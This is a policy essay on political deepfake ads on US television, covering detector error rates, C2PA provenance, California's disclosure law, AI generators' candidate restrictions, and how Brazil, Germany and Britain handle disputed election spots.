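Suppose a company screens 10,000 political ads, 500 of which are deceptive deepfakes. If its detector catches 90% of the deepfakes and wrongly flags 5% of the other ads, it will flag 450 deepfakes and 475 other ads. Only about 49% of its flags will be correct, and it will miss 50 deepfakes.

The result is poor because honest ads outnumber deceptive ones by 19 to 1, so the detector flags more honest ads than deceptive ones, even with a low error rate and a high success rate. If only 1% of the ads were deceptive, about 15% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

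If 40% of the ads were candidate ads on broadcast stations, and the screening tool flagged them at the same rate as other ads, automatically blocking flagged ads would stop 370 candidate ads. About 190 would be honest and 180 deceptive, and blocking either kind would be unlawful.

Most detectors that have been tested are worse than this hypothetical one. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, about 70% of them AI-made or AI-altered. To imitate reposting, they compressed each video one to 20 times, using settings they had measured on six social platforms. They also asked 212 undergraduates and 13 specialists to judge 22 of the videos.

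The table shows the results of applying some of their error rates to the 10,000 ads, assuming that every deceptive ad is AI-made and no honest ad contains AI.

| Detector | Deceptive ads flagged, of 500 | Honest ads flagged, of 9,500 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary detector | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| D3 | 370 | 4,171 | 8% |
| Skyra-RL | 138 | 238 | 37% |
| WaveRep | 60 | 48 | 56% |
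| Human viewers | 223 | 3,145 | 7% |

D3 had the best overall score of the 18 detectors, but a flag from it would raise the chance that an ad is deceptive only from 5% to 8%, which is barely useful. Most of WaveRep's flags are correct, but it misses 440 of the 500 deepfakes. When the researchers set each detector to flag no more than 1% of genuine videos, none caught more than 15% of the fakes. The human figures rest on very few clips, but they give little reason to think that a salesperson glancing at an ad would do better.

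These rates may be too pessimistic for political ads, because campaigns normally deliver clean files and compression can weaken detection. Liu and colleagues found that WaveRep fell from a strong score to near chance within five rounds of compression. But they also found that newer generators and unfamiliar content weakened some detectors before any compression.

In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 political images and 173 political videos that circulated between 2018 and September 2025. They reported AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine item, which is 50% for guessing. The best detector from a university or government scored about 74% on video. Paid tools generally did better but still struggled.

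An AUC alone doesn't determine how many ads a detector would flag. If the scores of fake and genuine videos follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 74% that wrongly flags 5% of honest ads would catch about 23% of deceptive ones. It would flag 113 deceptive ads and 475 honest ones, so 19% of its flags would be correct. Under the same assumption, the imaginary detector would need an AUC of about 98%.

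Better detectors exist, at least in the laboratory. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) describes one whose average AUC stayed above 92% on one test set after a single heavy compression, which is closer to what happens to an ad on its way to a station. With an AUC of 92%, about 40% of the flags would be correct at the same false-alarm rate. That is a large improvement, but not enough to justify blocking ads without human review.

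A detector is much more useful on ads that are already suspect for another reason. Suppose a company runs it only on 200 ads that have drawn complaints, and half of them are fakes. The hypothetical detector would flag 90 fakes and five genuine ads, so about 95% of its flags would be right. Even D3's flags would be right 63% of the time. The assumption that half are fakes is a guess, and candidates complain about accurate ads too. Still, it makes more sense to test disputed third-party ads than to scan everything.

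### What a detector cannot decide

Not all AI-made ads are deceptive, though the arithmetic above treats the two categories as the same. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 ads are deceptive deepfakes and another 2,000 use AI harmlessly, for backgrounds or crowd scenes. A detector that recognized AI perfectly would flag 2,500 ads, and only 20% of them would be deceptive.

A screen that only detects AI-generated content would pass any deception that doesn't involve AI. The Priorities USA ad that spliced Donald Trump's remarks about COVID used real footage, and so did the ad that recycled an old endorsement of Kevin Kiley. Lin and colleagues note that such edits can be as persuasive and damaging as deepfakes, but that detection research often overlooks them.

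Satire is even harder to screen for. Everyone in the Colorado dispute over the video of Cathy Kipp agreed that it was AI-generated, but no analysis of its pixels could have shown whether it was parody.

When the FCC proposed its notice in 2024, the privacy group EPIC urged it to require stations to say which parts of an ad AI had created or altered. The group thought a bare statement that an ad used AI could blur the difference between true and false content. The advice applies equally to screening, where a result such as "the opponent's voice is synthetic from second 4 to second 22" gives a reviewer something specific to check, unlike a score such as "82% AI."

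Some detectors now explain their findings in words, but that doesn't make them accurate. Liu's team tested five of these detectors, and none caught more than 28% of the fakes.

A general-purpose AI model that can search news archives may help more, because it can look for a record of the speech. Lin and colleagues suggest that search access may partly explain why paid tools did better. For a super PAC's version of "King James", a model could find the 2021 debate behind the "six genders" line and show the reviewer how the wording changed. It would be less useful for an ad about a county commissioner whose speeches nobody recorded, and someone would still have to decide whether mock scripture is a joke.

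### How much AI content campaigns produce

Gueorguieva and colleagues studied 12,977 candidates for Congress, governor, attorney general, state legislature and mayor. They found 8,171 campaign sites and 4,246 X accounts, and took 2,076 emails from an archive. They scored the text with Pangram, a commercial detector, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether each image was AI-generated.

The software flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples and 6.1% of about 105,000 images. The researchers also scored each campaign from 0 (no detectable AI) to 1. The average score rose significantly from 2024 to 2025 in races for the US House and both chambers of state legislatures. Among candidates with both a website and an X account in the data, the X posts scored higher. Only one website disclosed that it contained AI-generated content.

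The image figure should be read with caution. The researchers checked their method on 340 images from an earlier study, which had labelled half of them as AI. GPT-5.4-mini agreed with 78.3% of the labels. It missed about a third of the AI images (16.5% of the sample) and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others (5.2% of the sample).

At that second error rate, the software would flag about 10% of a collection with no AI images in it, but it flagged only 6.1% of the campaign images. So either campaign photographs are easier to judge than the test images or some of the earlier study's labels were wrong. Either way, 6.1% is not a reliable estimate of how many campaign images were AI-made. Some of the 505 flagged images that carried no disclosure may have been ordinary photographs.

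As a cross-check, the researchers looked at spending reports and found that 129 candidates in their data had reported paying for AI tools. The software detected no AI content from about half of them, but it didn't necessarily miss any, since most of those tools were for tasks such as contacting voters and transcribing meetings. Only four of the candidates had paid for tools that can generate images or other media.

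The study did not examine video, so it can't show how many television ads contain deepfakes. It does show that detectable AI content is already common and often mundane, so a system that treats any use of AI as suspicious would send reviewers a lot of harmless material.

### Signed records of how a file was made

A station could read a record that came with the file instead of guessing from the picture. *What is Media Provenance?*, a guide from the news standards body IPTC, defines provenance as information that proves where a piece of media came from and how people edited it.

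The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera, editing program or AI generator records what it did, adds a mathematical fingerprint of the file, and signs both with a secret key. A program that edits the file later can add its own signed entry. Anyone can check the signatures, and if someone changes the file without recording it, the file will no longer match the fingerprint.

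If a valid record from an AI company shows that its software generated a clip, the station can rely on it without worrying about false alarms, which is a big advantage over detection. But a file without a record could be a fake, an old recording, or a new recording that lost its record when somebody exported it.

#### Where the record gets lost

A campaign's editor may combine clips from several sources and export a new file. A delivery service may convert it, and the station may convert it again for its playout system. Any program along the way that doesn't support the standard can drop the record.

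In November 2026, SMPTE, the engineering society that writes many television standards, published a report drawing on a survey of 127 media professionals. SMPTE called for ways to preserve provenance through editing, conversion, distribution and archiving, and inside MXF, a file format that broadcasters use. *SMPTE Publishes Engineering Report on Content Authenticity* (Priestley, 2026) also includes SMPTE's caution that provenance can't establish whether content is truthful.

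Two months earlier, Sony and Reuters had announced a near-live system for carrying C2PA records through editing, packaging and distribution, which they called a world first (Priestley, 2026, *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS*). If the system was new for Reuters, one of the world's largest news agencies, a small station in Texas is unlikely to have it.

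Getting provenance data to the viewer is a separate problem. Kodera (2026) reported on the site ITmedia that Japanese broadcasters cannot carry C2PA data on their broadcast signal. A watermark could help, because this faint pattern in the picture or sound can survive conversion and point back to the signed record. Simmons and Winograd, of the watermarking company Verance, analyzed how C2PA and watermarks could work together when people repost broadcast news on social media. *Content Credentials*, guidance that the US Department of Defense published with allied security agencies in January 2025, recommends ways to preserve provenance information and favors the more durable kind of record.

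A station that only wants to screen ads needs the record to survive until the ad arrives, not until the ad airs. Whether it survives mostly depends on the campaign's editor and the delivery service, but a campaign that wants to hide its use of AI can remove the record.

Provenance may be more useful to the person depicted. If Talarico's campaign signed its recordings of his speeches, it could attach them to a complaint about a super PAC's altered clip, and the station could quickly confirm that nobody had changed the recordings. Signed recordings wouldn't prove that an invented speech never took place.

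### California's AI Transparency Act

California now requires AI companies to create such records. Its AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026, and initially applied to generators with more than a million monthly users. On September 30 the state enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 extends the law to any company that makes a generative AI system publicly accessible in California, whatever its size.

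Each company must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio its system creates or alters, as far as this is technically feasible. Minor changes, such as cropping or adjusting color, don't require one. The disclosure must identify the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation, and be extremely difficult to remove. The company must also offer a free tool that lets anyone check an uploaded file for the disclosure.

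SB 1000 dropped an earlier rule that companies offer users a visible label, so voters may see no label on an AI-generated ad. A station that suspects a particular generator can still upload the ad to that company's detection tool. It may have to try several companies' tools, and a negative result proves little if an editor has reworked the clip.

The act doesn't apply to a station merely because it airs an ad. But SB 1000 removed an exemption for services that provide television and streaming programs, so a media group that offers advertisers its own AI video generator should get legal advice. The act doesn't conflict with Section 315 because it regulates the maker of the software.

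Large online platforms will have to detect and display provenance data from January 2027, and the act will cover makers of cameras and other recording devices in 2028. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), the penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The state enforces the law, and a candidate can't sue under it. The laws signed on September 30 also prohibit deleting a digital watermark, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

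Gueorguieva and colleagues note that Colorado's 2024 law similarly requires election deepfakes themselves to carry data identifying the tool and the time of creation. They expect collecting this data across many campaigns to take considerable technical work. The state laws will help most with campaigns that use mainstream tools and don't try to hide it, and those campaigns might well have answered a station's question honestly anyway.

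### Generators that refuse to depict candidates

An AI company can also decline to generate deceptive content for a campaign ad. A station may have to air the finished ad, but candidates have no federal right to an AI company's help in making it.

Before the 2024 elections, several companies restricted the use of their AI tools to imitate politicians. ElevenLabs, which sells voice-cloning software, said it would block clones of the candidates for US president and British prime minister. Midjourney, an image generator, blocked requests for pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. OpenAI said that in the month before the US vote, ChatGPT refused about 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Biden and Tim Walz.

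In March 2025 OpenAI changed its rules, releasing an image generator that could depict adult public figures and letting those who objected opt out. An opt-out works better for a senator with a large staff than for a school board candidate who has never heard of it.

The case for refusing is strongest for realistic video or audio of a candidate saying something he or she never said. A refusal stops the fake before anyone sees it, which no complaint or lawsuit can do, and a company can apply the same rule to every party. Refusing would also spare stations from having to air fakes they cannot lawfully reject.

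But refusals work badly against a determined campaign. The software used to make "King James" did not block it. Liu and colleagues made many of their fakes with Wan 2.2, Hunyuan 1.5 and LTX-2, which anyone can download and run without a company's permission. A filter that checks for names may catch Trump's but miss Vikki Goodwin's, and a user may be able to get around it by uploading her photograph without naming her.

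A broad refusal also blocks parody. Christopher Kohls's fake Kamala Harris ad and the video of Kipp as a clerk would both have broken a rule against depicting politicians without their consent. A court found that California could not ban the sort of parody Kohls makes, but he would have no constitutional claim against a company that refused to make it. OpenAI's 250,000 refusals presumably included jokes, school projects and news illustrations, and the total doesn't show how many requests were for deceptive images.

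Screening could also hurt small campaigns, because a well-funded campaign can hire an editor who runs a downloadable model, while a challenger with two volunteers probably depends on whatever a popular app allows. A rule against making any political content would hurt small campaigns much more than a ban on faking opponents. Gueorguieva's team found that few of the campaigns that reported paying for AI bought image or media generators, which suggests that the narrower ban would leave most of their everyday uses alone. The evidence is thin because free tools don't appear in spending reports and the study ended in 2025.

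Under a narrower rule, an AI company could refuse to generate realistic depictions of a candidate without that candidate's consent, but allow cartoons and other images that nobody would mistake for a recording. A challenger who can't afford a studio could generate an ad with his own face and voice once the company confirmed his identity. The company would have to judge what looks realistic, and it would still turn away satirists whose jokes depend on realism, but it would make that judgment before a broadcaster was obliged to air the ad.

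## Choosing a rule: options for lawmakers

A state legislature can punish a campaign for making a deepfake, but only Congress can change what a station must do with it. Congress could keep the present law, or require either sponsors or carriers to label AI footage. It could let stations refuse an ad that a court or agency has found to be a deepfake, or one that is manifestly unlawful. It could also repeal the access duties (reasonable access, equal opportunities and the no-censorship rule).

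These rules differ in who decides, and some produce a decision much sooner than others. A weak rule allows forgeries to air and a strong one keeps some genuine recordings off the air, and nobody can undo either mistake once people have voted.

Germany, Brazil and the United Kingdom have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. They guarantee political parties airtime, so their stations receive finished spots that they did not make and may not want to air. Their experience is an imperfect guide, though, because none of the three countries lets a campaign buy as much television as it can afford.

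### A false confession on the last weekend

Suppose a Senate nominee's committee buys eight spots a day on one station, from the Friday before the election through Monday. In each of the 32 spots, a fake version of the opponent confesses to taking a bribe, and then the nominee approves the message. The opponent's lawyers complain on Friday evening, but they have no original recording to send because the confession never took place.

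| Rule | Who judges the ad | Spots that air, of 32 | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | Voters | 32 | The opponent can only reply, and sue the sponsor later |
| Sponsor must label | The sponsor, then a regulator after the vote | 32, labeled if the sponsor is honest | A dishonest sponsor gains from lying |
| Carrier must label | The station, relying on the sponsor's answer | 32, perhaps labeled | A genuine recording may carry a false warning |
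| Refusal after a finding | A judge or agency | 16 if the ruling takes one day, 24 if it takes two | A genuine ad may lose the final days |
| Refusal if manifestly unlawful | The station, then a judge | 0 if the forgery is obvious, 32 if it is not | A genuine ad stays off until a judge restores it |
| Repeal | The station | Anywhere from 0 to 32 | A genuine ad stays off, with no appeal |

How sure the decision-maker should be before stopping an ad depends on how bad it is to suppress a genuine recording compared with airing a fake. If lawmakers think suppression is three times as bad, the decision-maker should stop the ad only when the chance that it is fake is above 75%. If they think it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. On Friday evening the station has a denial from one campaign and an assurance from the other, which would rarely make a careful person 75% sure that the ad is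 fake.

### Keeping the present law

The main argument for leaving the law alone is that the harm is still mostly a prediction. The best-known candidate deepfakes of 2026 ran online, and nobody has shown that a deepfake aired on television changed an election result. The present rule also never keeps a genuine ad off the air, and it doesn't let station owners favor a side.

In the test case, the opponent can buy matching time. Answering all 32 spots at $500 each would cost $16,000, a small sum for most Senate campaigns but a large one for a candidate for county commissioner. The reply also comes too late for anyone who saw the ad on Friday and voted early on Saturday.

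### Putting a label on the ad

Lawmakers could require the sponsor to disclose AI use, since the sponsor is the one party that knows how the ad was made. Brazil does this in *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), the latest revision of the advertising rules set by its national electoral court (TSE). Whoever is responsible for an ad with synthetic content must say so prominently and name the technology that produced it. Online services that sell political promotion must provide a field for declaring AI use.

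Congress could enforce a similar duty without asking stations to judge the ads. Federal candidates already give stations a written certification to get the discounted rate. Congress could add a question to it asking whether the ad shows a real person saying or doing something that never happened, and let stations refuse ads that arrive without an answer. The station would check for a signature and wouldn't have to review the video.

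This would probably catch careless campaigns and embarrass some bold ones, but it would do less about the forged confession. A campaign willing to forge one may also be willing to sign a false form, and any penalty would come after the vote. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments suggest that even an honest label might not undo the confession's effect.

Making the station responsible for labeling AI-generated content, as the FCC proposed in 2024, adds little, because the station knows only what the sponsor tells it. The main gain is that a campaign could not make the label too small to notice. If the law also required stations to act on complaints, their staff would have to decide quickly whether a disputed recording, such as a candidate's apparent confession, was real. Congress could extend broadcasters' immunity to labels they add in good faith, but that would not protect a candidate whose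 genuine recording aired with a warning.

### Refusal after a finding: Brazil's electoral court

Brazil bans paid political ads on radio and television and gives parties free time instead. Its 1997 elections law forbids stations to censor those programs in advance, so a Brazilian station is in much the same position as an American one. Unlike the United States, however, Brazil has a specialized court, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), whose judges can order a spot off the air within days.

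The court's rules have banned deepfakes since 2024. As the TSE (2026) quotes it, the ban covers synthetic audio or video that creates or alters a person's image or voice to harm or favor a candidacy, "even with authorization." It is much broader than the American state laws, since it prohibits a flattering fake that the person depicted has approved.

The 2026 revision added two rules that matter for forgeries released late in a campaign. Nobody may publish new synthetic content that uses the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, even with a label, from 72 hours before voting ends until 24 hours after. When manipulation would be too hard for the complainant to prove, a judge may require the sponsor to show how AI was used and that the information is true.

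#### What the court did in 2026

The presidential race went to a runoff on October 25 between President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of former president Jair Bolsonaro.

The court acted quickly against television ads. On Sunday, August 30, Judge Estela Aranha suspended a spot by Lula's coalition that presented accusations against Flávio Bolsonaro as a mock official document. According to Band's *Justiça determina retirada de propaganda de Lula contra Flávio Bolsonaro*, the stations received an order to stop airing it immediately, and Bolsonaro won a right of reply. Free airtime had opened that Friday, so the spot had run for three days at most. RedeTV!'s *André Mendonça suspende propaganda de Lula que liga Flávio Bolsonaro a milícias* (2026) reported on October 16 that another judge had suspended a second Lula spot. Neither spot is known to have used AI.

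The AI cases mostly arose online. In August the TSE confirmed part of an interim order against a congressman's unlabeled video, which realistically showed public figures in a football match, with a caption disparaging a presidential hopeful. In September it ordered Flávio Bolsonaro to delete a deepfake linking Lula's son to embezzlement at the social security agency, or pay a fine, as Tarde's *TSE manda apagar vídeo de Flávio Bolsonaro que associa Lulinha a desvios* (2026) reported.

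The most disputed video showed an AI version of Jair Bolsonaro endorsing his son at their party's convention. *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the avatar as a way around a ban on the former president's communications. More than 50 other election cases could depend on the court's ruling, according to *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026).

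Brazil's electoral court voted four to three on September 1 not to act against the video. Under the test the judges adopted, as reported in Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026), AI content is a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a real recording, and the ban applies only to election advertising. Ribeiro (2026), in *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*, noted that the election's most talked-about deepfake did not meet this definition.

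The new test is hard to reconcile with a judgment from May. In a case from the 2024 race for mayor of Fortaleza, the TSE (2026) unanimously rejected an appeal by the candidate Evandro Leitão and held that a deepfake is unlawful even without proof that it could mislead voters. That judgment came 19 months after the election, so even a specialized court is fast only at the first stage.

#### What Congress could borrow

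Brazil shows that a judge can stop a television spot within a few days in the middle of a national campaign, and that such a power can spread widely. Aranha suspended the August spot because it gave voters the impression that Bolsonaro currently faced serious charges, which she thought took the facts badly out of context. American campaigns routinely make that kind of accusation. *TSE manda retirar do ar publicações de Lula, Janja e deputados* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reported an order against posts by Lula, his wife and several members of Congress that criticized Bolsonaro. The order took effect before the full court had reviewed it. *Brazil Court Bars False Posts Before Vote* (Morales, 2026) reported that, the day before the runoff, two politicians were under an order not to publish false posts, with a fine of $20,000 for each one.

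An American version should therefore ask the judge to decide only whether the person in the video said or did what it shows, not whether the ad is fair. In the test case, the judge could do this by asking the sponsor for the source recording, with its date and place. Brazil's shift in the burden of proof is useful here because the opponent cannot prove that a conversation never took place.

Artigo 19 (2026), a free-expression group, pointed out risks of the shift when the rule was new. A campaign may have a genuine recording from a frightened employee and be unable to reveal its source. A judge could review the evidence in private, but some campaigns would drop the ad rather than expose the source. The electoral lawyer Alberto Rollo supported the shift but told The Rio Times that forensic analysis can't always identify manipulation with certainty. Some disputes may therefore remain unresolved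 when the campaign ends.

Federal district judges are better placed than an agency to make the finding. When WAGA sued over Daniel Becker's film in 1992, the judge ruled within two days, while Colorado's officials spent sixteen weeks on the Kipp complaint. The Federal Election Commission has an even number of seats divided between the parties, and one party usually holds a majority at the FCC.

At WAGA's speed, a complaint filed on Friday evening would produce a ruling on Sunday evening, after 24 of the 32 spots had aired, so it could stop only the last eight. If the finding applied to the video instead of to one station, every station with the same ad could drop it on Monday. The prospect of a ruling might also deter the sponsor, since news that a judge had found the ad to be a forgery would be damaging on the last day of a campaign.

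Congress could also limit the finding's legal effect. In Brazil the judge orders the ad off the air, but an American statute could just remove the ad's protection under the no-censorship rule and let the station decide whether to run it. The candidate could still post the video anywhere else, which makes the ruling easier to defend than an injunction against speech. Congress would need to preserve broadcaster immunity until the station receives the ruling, or stations would be liable for ads they were still required to air.

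A reply needs a deadline too. Brazil's elections law gives the court 72 hours to decide a right-of-reply request. If an offense comes too late for the normal schedule, the reply can run even in the last 48 hours before the vote, but the court must approve its wording. In the test case, a rule like this would give the opponent free airtime on Monday, though a judge would have to edit a candidate's speech.

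### Refusal of manifestly unlawful ads: Germany and Britain

German public broadcasters must give parties free airtime before elections. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court, ruling on spots by small communist parties, held that a broadcaster may refuse a spot only if it violates the general criminal law and the violation is evident and not minor. In doubtful cases, the broadcaster must therefore air the spot. A broadcaster may not reject a spot because it considers the party hostile to the constitution.

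Courts applied the rule to two versions of one ad before the European election of May 26, 2019. The NPD, a far-right party, submitted a spot with the slogan "Migration kills," and the national broadcaster ZDF refused it as incitement to hatred. The lower courts agreed, and on April 27 the Constitutional Court declined to intervene. The party then changed the spot, and the Berlin broadcaster rbb refused the new version too. On May 15 the Constitutional Court ordered rbb to air it because this version was not an evident violation.

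Because the station decides first, it can keep the ad off the air from the start, which a rule that waits for a judge cannot do. If the station is wrong, a court can correct it during the campaign. The German courts did so with 11 days to spare, but a refusal on the last Friday before an election would leave a court four days.

The rule's main weakness is that it works best against crude forgeries, which deceive the fewest people. German law makes it a crime to knowingly spread a damaging falsehood about someone, so the forged confession could be illegal. But if the fake is convincing and the sponsor insists that it is real, the crime isn't evident to the station, and the ad runs.

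The United States could not simply copy the rule, because defamation is not a federal crime. Congress would first have to define the unlawful act. It could prohibit campaigns from broadcasting a realistic fake of a candidate when they know the events shown never happened, make violations a federal offense, and let stations refuse ads that plainly commit it. This rule would work better for a false voting date than for a fake confession.

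#### Taste and decency

Britain is an example of a broader standard. It bans paid political advertising on television and gives free broadcasts to parties that field enough candidates. In the 2001 general election the ProLife Alliance, which opposes abortion, qualified for one in Wales. The BBC and the other broadcasters refused its film because it showed aborted fetuses at length. The party eventually broadcast the film's soundtrack with the word "censored" in place of the pictures.

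In *R (ProLife Alliance) v BBC* (2003), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, voted four to one to uphold the refusal. Broadcasters had a duty to avoid material that offended good taste or decency. The majority accepted that Parliament could apply that duty to election broadcasts and thought the broadcasters had applied it properly. Lord Scott, dissenting, thought that likely offense to many viewers did not justify keeping a party's lawful message from voters. In *Becker*, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit had barred stations from even moving such images to a late hour.

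A taste rule would not stop the fake confession, because a man calmly admitting to a bribe doesn't offend decency. It would also let stations reject real images, and a challenge to that decision might not be settled before the election. The ProLife Alliance got the final ruling on its rejected broadcast almost two years after the vote.

The Representation of the People Act 1983 is a better British model. It prohibits trying to affect an election with false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct. A court can temporarily bar someone from repeating such a statement on prima facie proof that it is false, meaning evidence that would be enough if unanswered. That standard lets courts act quickly, but it is probably too low for American courts, which rarely stop speech before trial.

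### Repealing the access duties

If Congress repealed the access duties, a station could reject the fake confession on Friday morning without asking anyone. It could also reject a genuine recording of a senator taking a bribe because its owner liked the senator. CNN already has this freedom, and a viewer who distrusts CNN can turn to another network, but a local race may have only a few stations that matter.

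An owner's bias can also do more harm than before. According to Broadcast Law Blog's *Is the Requirement that Broadcasters Give Lowest Unit Rates to Political Candidates*, the FCC released an order in autumn 2026 eliminating the 39% national cap on television ownership. A large group that refused a presidential candidate's ads could do so in many cities at once.

Stations might not benefit much from the freedom to censor candidate ads, because they would lose broadcaster immunity along with the no-censorship rule. A rival's lawyers could then scare them into dropping accurate candidate ads, as they can with super PAC ads now.

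Congress could repeal only the no-censorship rule and keep reasonable access, though total repeal would be simpler. Under the partial repeal, a station would have to sell a Senate nominee time but could reject any particular ad. That would solve the problem of the confession, but stations would face pressure to rule on ordinary exaggeration, which would create disputes about nearly every other attack ad.

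### Whether the access duties are constitutional

A court could settle part of this before Congress does. The Supreme Court last upheld an access duty in *CBS v. FCC* (1981), by six votes to three. The networks argued that having to sell President Carter airtime intruded on their editorial discretion. Chief Justice Burger, who had also written *Tornillo*, wrote that a broadcaster enjoys exclusive use of "a limited and valuable part of the public domain" and takes on public obligations with it. The Court then quoted *Red Lion* for the principle that the government may make a licensee share its frequency.

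Burger's second reason was that candidates and voters have First Amendment interests of their own. He stressed that the right was narrow: it belongs only to federal candidates, who can use it only to advance their candidacies and only once a campaign has begun. He also noted that the Court had never approved a general right of access to the media. But the duty still depends on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, because the Court held in *Tornillo* that much the same First Amendment interest was not enough to bind newspapers.

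#### The broadcasters' argument

In July 2026 the National Association of Broadcasters (2026) told the FCC that the equal opportunities rule violates the First Amendment. ABC had asked the agency to confirm that its talk show *The View* counts as a news interview program, and the FCC had invited comments on whether the statute was constitutional.

The association argued that strict scrutiny should apply because the rule depends on what a station broadcasts and leaves officials to decide which programs are real news. In its view, *Red Lion* was based on the conditions of 1969 and no longer applies because those conditions have ended. There were 7,411 broadcast stations then and 21,626 in March 2026, and a third of the television permits in a 2022 auction went unsold. As a legal parallel, it cited *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court declined to let rulings about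 the internet of the 1990s control a case about today's internet.

The association quotes and answers several groups that had defended the law two weeks earlier. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, said that Section 315 is content neutral and helps coverage of candidates. The media ministry of the United Church of Christ pointed out that the Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*. The Center for American Rights argued that *Red Lion* was about a shortage of spectrum, and that the abundance of information elsewhere is irrelevant.

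The strongest reply is that unsold permits show that some frequencies have no buyers, but not that a newcomer could get a permit in Dallas. Still, the Court in *Red Lion* also worried that a few licensees would monopolize public debate, and that fear is hard to justify now that Americans spend more time streaming video than watching broadcast and cable television combined.

The association's other arguments fit paid ads less well than talk shows. It noted that California's primary for governor had 61 candidates, each of whom could claim time. That is a serious burden on a station that gives one of them a free interview, but rivals who want to match an ad have to pay for their time. The association also relied on the Court's statement that preventing corruption is the only permissible ground for restricting political speech. The Court was writing about limits on campaign money, and it has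 upheld other limits on political speech, such as a ban on campaigning close to polling places.

TechFreedom (2026) directly challenged *CBS v. FCC*, arguing that the Florida law in *Moody*, like the reasonable-access requirement, protected only candidates during campaigns, and that the Court still found it unconstitutional. This overstates the ruling, because the Court sent the Florida case back without striking the law down. But the majority's reasoning makes it hard to see why a station should have to carry a candidate whom a platform may exclude, unless the use of broadcast frequencies justifies treating stations differently. Lower courts must follow *CBS* until the Supreme Court says otherwise.

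#### If Section 315 falls in part

The association challenged the equal opportunities rule but did not ask to end the no-censorship rule, though both are in Section 315(a). Under the Communications Act, if a court strikes down one provision, the rest survives. A court could therefore end a rival's right to matching time and leave the ban on censorship in place. In the test case, the station would then still have to air the confession 32 times but could refuse to sell the opponent any spots in reply. A federal candidate could still claim reasonable access, but a candidate for governor could not.

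In late October, the Republican National Committee, the Texas Republican Party and four candidates sued the FCC in a federal court in Texas, arguing that the lowest unit charge unconstitutionally favors candidates over parties that speak on the same issues. Broadcast Law Blog noted that the argument could extend to other political buyers, such as PACs. The no-censorship rule favors candidates in the same way, so a super PAC could use a win for the committee to argue that stations must air its deepfakes too.

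Options that loosen a station's duties are easier to defend against the broadcasters' argument than a labeling rule for carriers, which adds a duty. They could still fail for the one-sidedness that helped defeat California's law. If Congress lets stations refuse deepfakes, the exception should therefore cover a forged endorsement as well as a forged confession.
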